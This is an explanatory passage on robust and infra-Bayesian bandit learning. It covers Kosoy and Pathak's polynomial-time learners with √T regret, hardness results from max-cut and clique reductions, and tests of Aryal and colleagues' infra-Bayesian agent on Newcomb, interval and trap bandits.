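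The full class of laws is too large for the market, so the proof replaces each law with a much vaguer one. For every state and step, the vaguer law has one recommended move and restricts only what happens after that move, using a single inequality. The vaguer law is true whenever the original is, and low regret on it implies low regret on the original, so the learner only has to estimate the vaguer laws.

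Tian and colleagues' bound was Õ(H²(SAT²)^(1/3)), where one factor of H comes only from allowing larger total rewards. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four moves. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √T in these games.

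## Can the learner's choices be computed in reasonable time?

A regret bound doesn't limit how much computing a learner does between rounds. With a few arms this hardly matters, since UCB and Exp3 only update a few numbers after each round. The algorithms for infinitely many arms need more computation. At the start of every cycle, IUCB searches all the arms and all the laws it hasn't ruled out for the pair with the highest guaranteed value. Kosoy gave no method for this search and acknowledged that the analysis "ignored computational complexity". Estimations-to-Decisions needs a simulated bettor for every law in a finite cover of the class. With ten parameters and ε = 0.01, such a cover has on the order of 10^40 laws.

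Kosoy and Pathak solved the problem for one family of robust bandits in October 2026. They call a learner efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of T and of the problem's size, and its regret is at most a fixed power of that size times T^q, for some q below 1. The problem's size is the length of its full description.

The second condition rules out delaying a long calculation until the number of rounds played matches the number of steps it takes. For example, a learner that needs a calculation of 2^50 steps could play any arm for the first 2^50 rounds and only then do the calculation. Its regret per round would eventually approach zero, but it would have learned nothing in the first quadrillion rounds.

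Choosing an arm can be hard to compute even in ordinary linear bandits. An optimistic learner keeps an ellipsoid of plausible values for the unknown vector θ, and looks for the arm x and the plausible θ with the highest reward x·θ. Because the reward is a product of two unknowns, a method that improves its answer step by step can get stuck at a poor one. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization*, prove that the search can be done in reasonable time if the arms form an ellipsoid centred at the origin or a polytope with few corners. If the arms form a cube in many dimensions, the search is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect it to have no fast method. Robust bandits add a further difficulty, because each arm's value is a minimum over nature's responses.

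### A family with an efficient learner

In Kosoy and Pathak's family, the arms fill a Euclidean ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and so do the outcomes. The reward is linear:

r(x,y) = a·x + b·y

A law is a set of linear equations on the mean outcome,

Ay + Bx + c = 0

where the matrices A and B and the vector c are unknown. Every law must allow at least one mean outcome at every arm, and its sine must be at least some known S above 0, which keeps its solutions from being nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

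The matrix A is the same for every arm, so changing the arm can shift the solution space but not rotate it. This makes the family narrower than the linear robust bandits that IUCB covers. The family includes stochastic linear bandits on a ball but excludes the traffic example, where the reward multiplies traffic by waiting times, and the patient example, where the possible outcomes form a simplex.

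For a small example, take the earlier disc of radius 1, with the horizontal coordinate as the reward, and let the arm x be a number between −1 and 1. The true law requires the mean outcome to have height 0.3 + 0.5x. The worst case is again the left end of a chord, so

v_h(x) = −√(1 − (0.3 + 0.5x)²)

The best arm is x = 1, which guarantees −0.6. As x decreases from 1, the guaranteed value falls to −1 at x = −0.6, then rises to −0.98 at x = −1. A search that starts at x = −0.8 and always moves uphill therefore stops at x = −1 instead of x = 1.

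The guaranteed value v_h has this valley shape throughout the family, meaning that it is a convex function of the arm. Because the equations are linear, the law allows the midpoint of any two arms' worst allowed means at the arm halfway between them. The halfway arm's guaranteed value is therefore at most the average of the other two. Since v_h is convex, its highest points lie on the boundary of the arm set. In one dimension there are only two ends to check, but in many dimensions there can be a vast number of separate peaks.

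### An ellipsoid of past outcomes

Kosoy and Pathak's first learner combines the arm x and the outcome y into a single list, w = (1, x, y), with d coordinates. The law's equations then have no constant term, so their solutions form a flat space L through the origin. A mean outcome y in the ball is possible at arm x exactly when w lies in L. In the disc example, w has four coordinates and L has three dimensions.

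If there were no randomness, each average outcome would give the learner one exact direction in L. Three suitable averages would then be enough to determine the law in the disc example. In practice an average is only close to L, so no observation can establish a direction with certainty. The learner instead keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has seen and thin in the others. A matrix V describes the ellipsoid, which contains the points where

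p(x,y) = wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1

The number p(x,y) measures how unfamiliar a combination of arm and outcome is.

The learner divides the game into blocks of n rounds. At first V is the identity matrix divided by n, so the ellipsoid is a tiny ball of radius 1/√n. In each block, the learner does the following:

1. For every arm, it takes the outcomes inside the ellipsoid as its guess of what nature can do there.
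2. If some arm has no such outcome, it picks that arm, because every law allows something at every arm and the ellipsoid must be missing it.
3. Otherwise, it picks the arm whose worst guessed outcome gives the highest reward.
4. It plays the arm for n rounds and computes the average outcome ȳ.
5. If w̄ = (1, x, ȳ) lies outside the ellipsoid, it replaces V with V + w̄w̄ᵀ, which stretches the ellipsoid enough to include w̄. Otherwise it leaves V unchanged.

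The learner is optimistic because it assumes that nature can only repeat what it has already done or produce linear combinations of it. If nature never uses some of the directions in L, the learner never discovers them, but this doesn't reduce its reward.

The regret bound depends on how many blocks change the ellipsoid. Each change more than doubles the determinant of V, which multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least 1.4. Since arms and outcomes are bounded, the ellipsoid can't keep growing at this rate, so at most about d(4 + 2 log₂ n) blocks can change it. In these informative blocks, the learner may incur up to a constant amount of regret in every round, for a total of about n log n.

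In the other, uninformative blocks, ȳ is among the outcomes that the learner guessed for the block's arm. The average reward is therefore at least the worst the learner expected from that arm, which is at least the worst it expected from the best arm. With high probability, this last value is at most about 1/√n below V_h, because an average of n outcomes lies only about 1/√n from L, and so do the points of an ellipsoid built from a small number of such averages. Converting this distance into a difference in reward introduces the factor 1/S + 1, as it did for IUCB. An uninformative block therefore loses about n × 1/√n = √n.

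There are at most T/n uninformative blocks, so the total regret is about

n log n + T/√n

Apart from logarithms, a block length of n = T^(2/3) makes the two terms equal and gives regret of order T^(2/3). The limit on the number of informative blocks has an effect only in long games. In the disc example, a million rounds give 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and the limit from the proof is above 100, so it has no effect. A billion rounds give 1,000 blocks, of which at most 176 can be informative.

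### Ending a block early

The first learner wastes time when an arm turns out badly, because it always finishes the block. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner can leave after any round, for which it needs a score that takes account of outcomes outside the ellipsoid. It scores each arm by

U(x) = min over y of [ r(x,y) + λ p(x,y) ]

where y ranges over the whole outcome ball and λ is a positive number. The first learner ignores unfamiliar outcomes altogether. The second considers all of them, but adds a bonus to their reward that grows with their unfamiliarity, so a bad outcome lowers the score less if nature has never produced anything like it.

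V now starts as the identity matrix. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and updates ȳ after every round. It ends the block after n rounds if

n × p(x,ȳ) ≥ 1

It then replaces V with V + n w̄w̄ᵀ, so that longer blocks count for more. In the first round every combination has p of at least 1, so the first block ends immediately. If the learner has already spent m rounds on exactly the same combination, a new block with it lasts about m rounds. But if ȳ moves a distance s in a direction the learner has never seen, the block ends once n × s² reaches about 1, so after 10,000 rounds a shift of 0.01 is enough to end it.

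The proof begins with a fact about familiar combinations. With high probability, no outcome at any arm has a reward more than c√p(x,y) below the arm's guaranteed value, where c depends on S, the dimensions and the logarithm of T. For every value of p,

λp + c²/(4λ) ≥ c√p

because the difference between the two sides is a square. The bonus λp therefore makes up for the shortfall, except for at most c²/(4λ), so the best arm's score is at least V_h − c²/(4λ). The learner's arm scores at least as high. By the definition of the score, the average outcome ȳ of its block must then satisfy

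V_h − r(x,ȳ) ≤ λ p(x,ȳ) + c²/(4λ)

Multiplying by n gives the regret of the whole block. The stopping rule keeps n × p(x,ȳ) at or below 4 even after the last round, so a block of n rounds loses at most 4λ + nc²/(4λ). The first part is the same however long the block is. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of V, so there are only about d log T blocks, and the total regret is of order

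λ log T + T/λ

apart from factors that depend on the dimensions and S. Setting λ = √T makes this about √T. For a billion rounds, T^(2/3) is a million, while √T is about 32,000.

An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, found this improvement to √T, working from Kosoy and Pathak's accumulated notes. They disclose that their paper grew out of a few months of research, including many brainstorming sessions with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. They had already proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, with some help from the models in finding literature. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix from their notes, over many rounds of feedback.

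With all its factors except logarithms, and with both balls rescaled to radius 1, the bound is

Õ(d × (1 + (1/S + 1)² ‖b‖² d_y) × √T)

where d_y is the number of outcome coordinates. No learner can do better than √T here, because the family includes stochastic linear bandits. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (2025) notes that the lower bound for those, of order D√T, holds when the arms fill a unit ball in D dimensions. Kosoy and Pathak's bound also reduces to about D√T in that case, since the reward is then the only outcome coordinate and S is 1.

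The constants are still large. In the disc example, S is 0.6 and the regret can't exceed 2T, but the full bound falls below 2T only after more than 500 billion rounds. Much of that delay comes from setting λ to √T regardless of S. The proof works for any λ, and the best choice for this example reduces the number of rounds to about 350 million.

### Turning the choice of arm into one maximisation

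Both learners have to find the arm with the highest score. Each score is a minimum over outcomes, and a hill-climbing search over the arms can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest score.

Kosoy and Pathak first use duality, which replaces the minimum with a maximum. For the second learner, they start from the identity

λ wᵀV⁻¹w = max over z of [ z·w − zᵀVz/(4λ) ]

where z is a list of d numbers. If λ, V and w are the single numbers 1, 1 and 3, for example, the left side is 9, and so is the right side, with its maximum at z = 6. Substituting this into the score gives a minimum over y of a maximum over z. A theorem by Maurice Sion allows the two to change places, because the expression is linear in y and concave in z, and both range over bounded convex sets.

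With z fixed, the minimum over y is easy. The part that depends on y is (b + z_y)·y, where z_y contains the entries of z that multiply the outcome. Its lowest value on the unit ball is minus the length of b + z_y. The score is therefore

U(x) = a·x + max over z of [ z_0 + z_x·x − ‖b + z_y‖ − zᵀVz/(4λ) ]

where z_0 and z_x are the entries of z that multiply 1 and the arm. Finding the best arm is now a single maximisation over x and z together.

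The first learner's score needs a slightly different argument, because its outcomes must lie in both the ball and the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak replace the point w with two copies, one restricted to each set, and use z to penalize any difference between them. The best choice of z makes the two copies agree.

The product z_x·x still keeps the problem from being convex, so Kosoy and Pathak use quadratic programming, the optimisation of a quadratic function under quadratic constraints. They replace the length ‖b + z_y‖ with an extra unknown s and require ‖b + z_y‖² ≤ s². For the second learner, the problem then has a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. The corresponding programs for the first learner have nine quadratic constraints.

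Quadratic programs are NP-hard in general. Minimising any quadratic function over a ball is easy, but the problem becomes NP-hard if an unlimited number of linear constraints can be added. Bienstock (2014), in *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem*, gives an algorithm for problems with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which defines an ellipsoid. For any ε between 0 and 1, the algorithm either proves that no point satisfies all the constraints or finds a point that violates each constraint by at most ε and has an objective value within ε of the best. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the input and in log(1/ε).

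Bienstock's algorithm first rewrites the constraints as quadratic equations whose unknowns lie on a sphere. Alexander Barvinok's earlier method determines in polynomial time whether a fixed number of such equations have a solution, at least approximately. The algorithm uses this method in a binary search for the best objective value, then fixes the coordinates of a near-optimal point one at a time.

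The longer the game, the more precise the learner's approximation must be. Zhang and colleagues show that in ordinary linear bandits, a learner that gets within a fixed percentage of the best optimistic value can have regret that grows in proportion to T. Kosoy and Pathak instead get within 1/T of the best score, which adds at most 1 to the total regret. Bienstock's running time depends on log(1/ε), which is log T at this precision, so the extra computation is manageable.

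The second learner also needs the solver only once per block. In the disc example, it chooses an arm at most about 80 times in a million rounds.

A polynomial running time can still be too long in practice, and Kosoy and Pathak report no implementation of either learner. Methods for more specific problems can be much faster. For ordinary linear bandits on ellipsoids, Zhang and colleagues wrote two programs that compute the optimistic choice in a thousand dimensions or more.

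### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several neighbouring families have no efficient learner unless a standard conjecture of computer science is false. Most of their proofs concern planning, or finding an arm with the best worst case when the law is known.

If planning is hard, learning is too, because an efficient learner would give an efficient planner. A planner that knows the law can simulate the game, always giving the learner the worst outcome the law allows for its arm. The regret in each simulated round then equals the gap between V_h and the guaranteed value of the arm the learner played. If the average regret is small, most of these arms must be nearly best, so the planner can pick a round at random and use its arm. With enough rounds, this arm is within any desired distance of the best with probability at least 2/3. The argument requires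 only that the worst outcome for a given arm is easy to compute.

The first change replaces the outcome ball with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. The proof uses maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

Given a network, the arm assigns a number to every link, and the squares of these numbers add up to at most 1. Each link has a direction, and its number counts as positive at one end and negative at the other. Adding these up gives a net total for every point. There are two outcomes for each point, "plus" and "minus", and one spare outcome. The reward is 0 for the spare and 1 for all the others. The law requires that, for every point,

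P(plus) − P(minus) = γ × (net total)

where γ is a small fixed number.

Nature wants the spare outcome as often as possible, so it never gives a positive probability to both plus and minus at the same point. The guaranteed value is therefore γ times the sum of the absolute values of the net totals. To maximise a sum of absolute values, the planner has to decide which totals should be positive and which negative, and this splits the points into two groups. A link within a group contributes nothing, because its number cancels out, whereas a link between the groups contributes twice its number. The maximin value is therefore

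V_h = 2γ × √(number of links in the largest cut)

In a triangle, the largest cut separates one point from the other two and contains two links. The best arm divides its weight equally between those links and guarantees about 2.83γ. Giving all three links equal weight guarantees at most 2.31γ. A triangle is easy to check by hand, but a network with 100 points has about 6 × 10^29 possible splits.

This hardness result applies to a common kind of problem, since the outcomes form a simplex whenever there are finitely many of them and the law restricts their probabilities. However, the proof only works if the number of outcomes grows with the network, so it doesn't show that a problem with eight outcomes, like the patient's, is hard.

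**Arms in a polytope.** The second change keeps the outcome ball but lets the arms form a polytope. Here each arm assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each point of the network, so the arm set is a cube. The outcome has one coordinate for each link and a final coordinate for the reward. The law requires each link's coordinate to equal γ times the difference between the numbers at its two ends.

The coordinates must fit inside the unit ball, so larger differences leave less room for the final coordinate, which limits how negative nature can make the reward. The best arm therefore maximises the sum of the squared differences. Some corner of the cube, where every number is 1 or −1, always reaches this maximum, and its signs again split the network into two groups. Each link between the groups adds 4 to the sum, so the best corner gives the largest cut.

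For 50 points, the cube has 100 faces but about 10^15 corners. Planning on this cube would be trivial in an ordinary linear bandit, because the learner could set each coordinate to 1 or −1 according to the sign of its coefficient. Zhang and colleagues' hardness result for cubes comes from optimism about an unknown θ. In a robust bandit, by contrast, the choice is hard even when the learner knows the law.

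Arms in a simplex are an exception. A simplex in D dimensions has only D + 1 corners, and because the guaranteed value is a convex function of the arm, it is highest at one of them. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner can therefore run Exp3 on the corners alone, which takes very little computing and gives regret of about √(D T).

Tangency doesn't cause the difficulty in either construction. The sine is at least 0.86 in the cube problem. In the simplex problem it shrinks as the network grows, but only at the rate of 1 over the square root of the number of points.

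**Equations that multiply the arm and the outcome.** The third change keeps both balls and the linear reward but lets the matrix A depend on the arm. The equations are then trilinear, meaning they are linear in the arm, the law's parameters and the outcome separately. Kosoy's linear robust bandits allow such equations.

The proof uses the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The arm determines a list of numbers q, one for each point and one for each link. The equations then fix the outcome in three stages. The first group of outcome coordinates must equal the numbers q_i divided by 2. Each coordinate in the second group must equal some q_i times a coordinate from the first, and each in the third some q_i times a coordinate from the second. The third group therefore contains products of three numbers from the list. The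 reward is the average of one such product per link, made from the link's own number and those of its two ends.

The reward is thus cubic in q, although it is linear in the outcome. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus (1965), the maximum reward for a given number of links is proportional to √(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the size of the largest clique. Anyone who could find a nearly best arm could therefore determine ω.

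In this problem, the law allows only one mean outcome at each arm, so nature cannot influence the mean. Every law in the class allows the same mean at a given arm, so there is also nothing to learn. The only difficulty is finding the best arm. Since IUCB's √T guarantee covers problems like this, IUCB cannot be implemented efficiently for its whole class unless the standard conjecture is false.

### Easy planning with hard learning

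Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak give an example, which lies outside their main family because it has a finite but very large number of arms and laws.

In an example with 100 points, each arm is a group of 10 points, and each law also corresponds to a group of 10. The outcome assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of points, and the reward is the average of the 45 numbers for pairs within the learner's chosen group. Under the law for a group U, the numbers for pairs inside U must have a mean of 1, and nature chooses the rest. If the learner knows the law, planning takes almost no computation, because U is the only group that guarantees a reward of 1.

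Suppose nature takes a network that contains a clique of 10 points, and in every round assigns 1 to each linked pair and 0 to every other pair. The law for that clique allows this, so the maximin value is 1. A group of 10 points that is not a clique lacks a link in at least one of its 45 pairs, so it earns at most 44/45. A learner that never plays a clique therefore falls short of the maximin value by at least 1/45 in every round, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

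The learner sees the entire network in the first round, so later rounds add no information. To keep its regret low, it still has to find a clique among about 17 trillion groups of 10. An efficient learner for all such problems would also be a fast randomised method for the clique problem.

Ordinary bandits can have the same gap. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of reward functions in which the payoff of one special action encodes a logical formula. In some of the functions, the formula's first solution identifies a second action, whose payoff identifies the best action. A learner with unlimited computing power can always identify the best action after two trials. Finding the best action is fast if the function is known, and finding a function in the class that fits the payoffs seen so far is also fast. But no polynomial-time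 learner can succeed on the whole class unless there is a fast randomised method for solving such formulas.

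## What have implemented agents shown?

Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026. It is a small program for problems with finitely many outcomes and no memory between rounds, and it doesn't use any of the algorithms with proved regret bounds. It implements the belief updating of the wider theory. UCB and IUCB don't need this updating because they never condition a credal set on observations.

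### Distributions with offsets

The agent's belief is a set of pairs, each made up of a weighted distribution and a number called an offset. If every weight is 1 and every offset is 0, this is an ordinary credal set. Under one pair, the value of an action is

weight × expected reward + offset

and the agent judges the action by the lowest value that any pair gives it.

A 2020 example by Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa) shows why the agent needs offsets. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

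The best plan to choose before the toss, without randomising, is to say "tails" whichever side comes up. This earns an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25.

If the coin lands heads and the agent only conditions both environments on this, saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst-case reward is 0 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its own plan.

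The reason is the offset, which is the expected reward each environment would have given in the case that didn't happen. Tails had probability 0.5, and on tails the plan would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. Both weights drop to 0.5, the probability of heads.

| Answer after seeing heads | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
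| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) also seeks a form of consistency over time for bandits without known probabilities. It gives each arm its own "nonlinear expectation" and then combines these expectations.

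Each environment's weight reflects the evidence for it. If an environment gave the observed result a probability of only 0.01, its weight drops to 0.01, and the agent's next choice hardly affects that environment's total. The program then rescales the whole set, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Updating never creates new extreme points, so the program only has to update the ones it has stored.

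### Mixing hypotheses and picking an arm

The program can combine hypotheses with or without weights. A weighted mixture averages the hypotheses' worst cases, while an unweighted mixture puts all their members into one set and takes the worst case overall. With the earlier loose and tight laws, arm A is worth 0.45 in an equally weighted mixture and 0.4 in an unweighted one. The designer can also nest mixtures, for example by using weights within each of two families of hypotheses but not between the families.

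For a bandit whose arms pay 1 or 0, the program stores only two numbers per arm, the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. A distribution is a list of possible reward probabilities p_i with weights c_i, and the probability it gives to a particular sequence of results is

Σ c_i × p_i^R × (1 − p_i)^(N−R)

Suppose p is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal weights, and an arm has paid 7 times in 10 pulls. The formula makes 0.7 about 30 times as probable as 0.3, as Bayes' rule does. This shortcut works because every p_i stays constant. The counts don't record whether the rewards came early or late, so they would not reveal that nature had changed an arm's probability halfway through.

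To choose an arm, the agent compares a list of candidate policies, each of which assigns a probability to every arm. It calculates each policy's lowest expected reward over the set of possible outcome distributions, picks the policy for which this value is highest, and draws an arm from that policy. In the bandit tests, it considers only the next reward and gives no bonus for exploring.

### Tests with known answers

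Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single precise hypothesis, a uniform prior over a grid of reward probabilities, and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent that had the same prior. The two agents got identical results on four two-armed bandits run with the same random seeds. This is expected, because the minimum over a set with one member is that member's value. The comparison shows that the program does Bayesian updating correctly in this case, but it doesn't test robustness.

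They also tried Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a player who faces a predictor. The player can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In this version the predictor reads the player's policy, including any randomisation, and is right with probability α if the policy picks one option with certainty.

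If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both boxes earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent made the better choice on both sides of this threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that the program can handle an environment that responds to the agent's policy instead of its action.

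### The interval test

Another test uses the two arms from the earlier example, whose reward probabilities can vary within [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8]. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain each probability is at a particular end of its range. One that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls the first arm.

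Regret is measured against the better arm under the true probabilities. The robust agent does worst when the arms' true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, where it loses 0.3 per round. The Bayesian agent does worst when they are 0.3 and 0.8, where it loses 0.5 per round. The simulated curves show a single run of each agent in its own worst case.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent in this comparison learns in any meaningful sense, and that a Bayesian could use priors other than point priors at the corners. A uniform prior over the allowed range would also favour the second arm. The test does show that a Bayesian has to add a prior to the stated intervals before it can act, and that some priors lead to the worse choice.

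The regret measure also doesn't match the robust agent's objective, which is to maximise guaranteed reward. The policy that does this need not have the smallest worst-case regret against the better arm. If nature sets both probabilities before the arm is drawn, an agent that picks the second arm at random in 62.5% of rounds has a worst-case regret of about 0.19 per round, less than the robust agent's 0.3. But its guaranteed reward is about 0.36, compared with the robust agent's 0.4.

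### The trap test

In the last experiment, the agent does learn. One arm has a reward probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each run takes place in either a safe world or a risky one. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The arms and the type of world stay the same for the whole run.

All the agents have the same prior over which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability to the world being risky, whereas the robust agent allows for both safe and risky worlds without assigning them probabilities. Aryal and colleagues tested a greedy Bayesian agent, which picks the arm with the highest expected reward, and one that uses Thompson sampling. Regret is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true world.

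| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Robust | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
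| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. A pull of the trap is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other arm. Regret counts this expected loss for each pull, whether or not the catastrophe occurs, so a median regret of 9.6 means the agent pulled the trap once in the median run, and 960 means it pulled the trap every round.

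The robust agent learns which arm is the 0.7 arm and avoids it, because in a risky world that arm is the trap. A success is evidence that the agent is pulling the 0.7 arm, so it becomes more inclined to switch. In a safe world, the same reasoning keeps it on the worse arm, and its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 rounds at a loss of 0.4 each.

The agent can't discover its mistake, because the arm it stays on behaves identically in safe and risky worlds. Only the other arm could show whether there is a trap, and a trapped arm has to be pulled about 300 times to have a 95% chance of producing a catastrophe, so 100 rounds are too few to establish that a world is safe. In a longer game, the robust agent would go on losing 0.4 per round. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of rounds.

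The robust agent's advantage depends on which agent it is compared with. If a greedy Bayesian assigns probability q to the world being risky, it values the 0.7 arm at 0.7 − 10q on average. This is below 0.3 when q is above 4%, so the Bayesian then avoids that arm. The badly wrong prior in the experiment, 1%, is below this threshold. A Bayesian that started at 50% would have acted almost exactly like the robust agent, since it would take more than 300 catastrophe-free pulls of the 0.7 arm to bring 50% down to 4%. The experiment is good evidence that a confident wrong prior can be disastrous, but not that Bayesian agents in general fail in risky worlds.

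The medians for mostly safe worlds also leave out the rare risky ones. A greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior has an average regret of about 600 in a risky world, which adds about 6 to its overall average when one world in a hundred is risky. Its overall average is then about 7, compared with about 39 for the robust agent. Caution therefore still increases average regret in this setting, but by less than the difference between the medians.

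The size of this loss depends on the benchmark. Suppose a law sets the worse arm's expected reward at exactly 0.3 and allows the better arm's to be anywhere from −9.3 to 0.7. The law's maximin value is then 0.3 per round, or 30 over 100 rounds. The robust agent's median run in a safe world earns about 30.4 in expectation, so it has no regret against this benchmark.

But that law isn't the best description of the experiment, because it would let nature set and remove the trap from round to round, whereas each world in the experiment is permanently safe or permanently risky. A designer of a robust bandit would treat the safe and risky worlds as separate laws, and the benchmark in a safe world would then be 0.7 per round. A learner with low regret on every law would eventually have to test the better arm. The agent doesn't do this, because its set contains both kinds of world without weights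 and it never explores for the sake of later rewards.

The robust agent did well in risky worlds partly because its designer had thought of the trap. With only safe worlds in its set, it would have pulled the trapped arm as readily as the misinformed Bayesian did. Without weights, the designer doesn't need to say how likely a danger is, but still has to decide which dangers to include.

### Algorithms that nobody appears to have run

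There appears to be no published implementation or simulation of IUCB, Estimations-to-Decisions for laws, or the polynomial-time learners, and no second infra-Bayesian agent. The papers by Kosoy, by Appel and Kosoy, and by Kosoy and Pathak support their algorithms only with proofs. The trap test can't replace the missing experiments, since it didn't include UCB or Exp3 either. The UCB bound would be useless in that test anyway. It is proportional to the range of the rewards, which is 1,001, so over 100 rounds it is far above 960, the largest possible expected loss.

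Simulations of neighbouring problems usually leave out the hard part of a robust bandit, learning the sets by acting. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies bandits in which the learner sees some information about the situation before it acts. In one experiment, a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset, and the situations may then follow any distribution within a total-variation distance of 0.2 of the original. The regret allows for the worst such change, and the simulation uses 1,000 datasets for each candidate difference between the actions. The experiment measures how a shortage of data on the best actions affects a robust policy, but the program doesn't choose which actions to try, and nature doesn't respond to its choices.

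Research on robust Markov decision processes has a similar gap. Appel and Kosoy observe that most of it assumes each set is a ball around a known kind of centre, and that the training data come from the centres. This suits a robot that trains in an accurate simulator before it operates in the real world. They mention one earlier work in which the learner interacts with the adversarial environment, but each set is either a single distribution or a set that the learner already knows.
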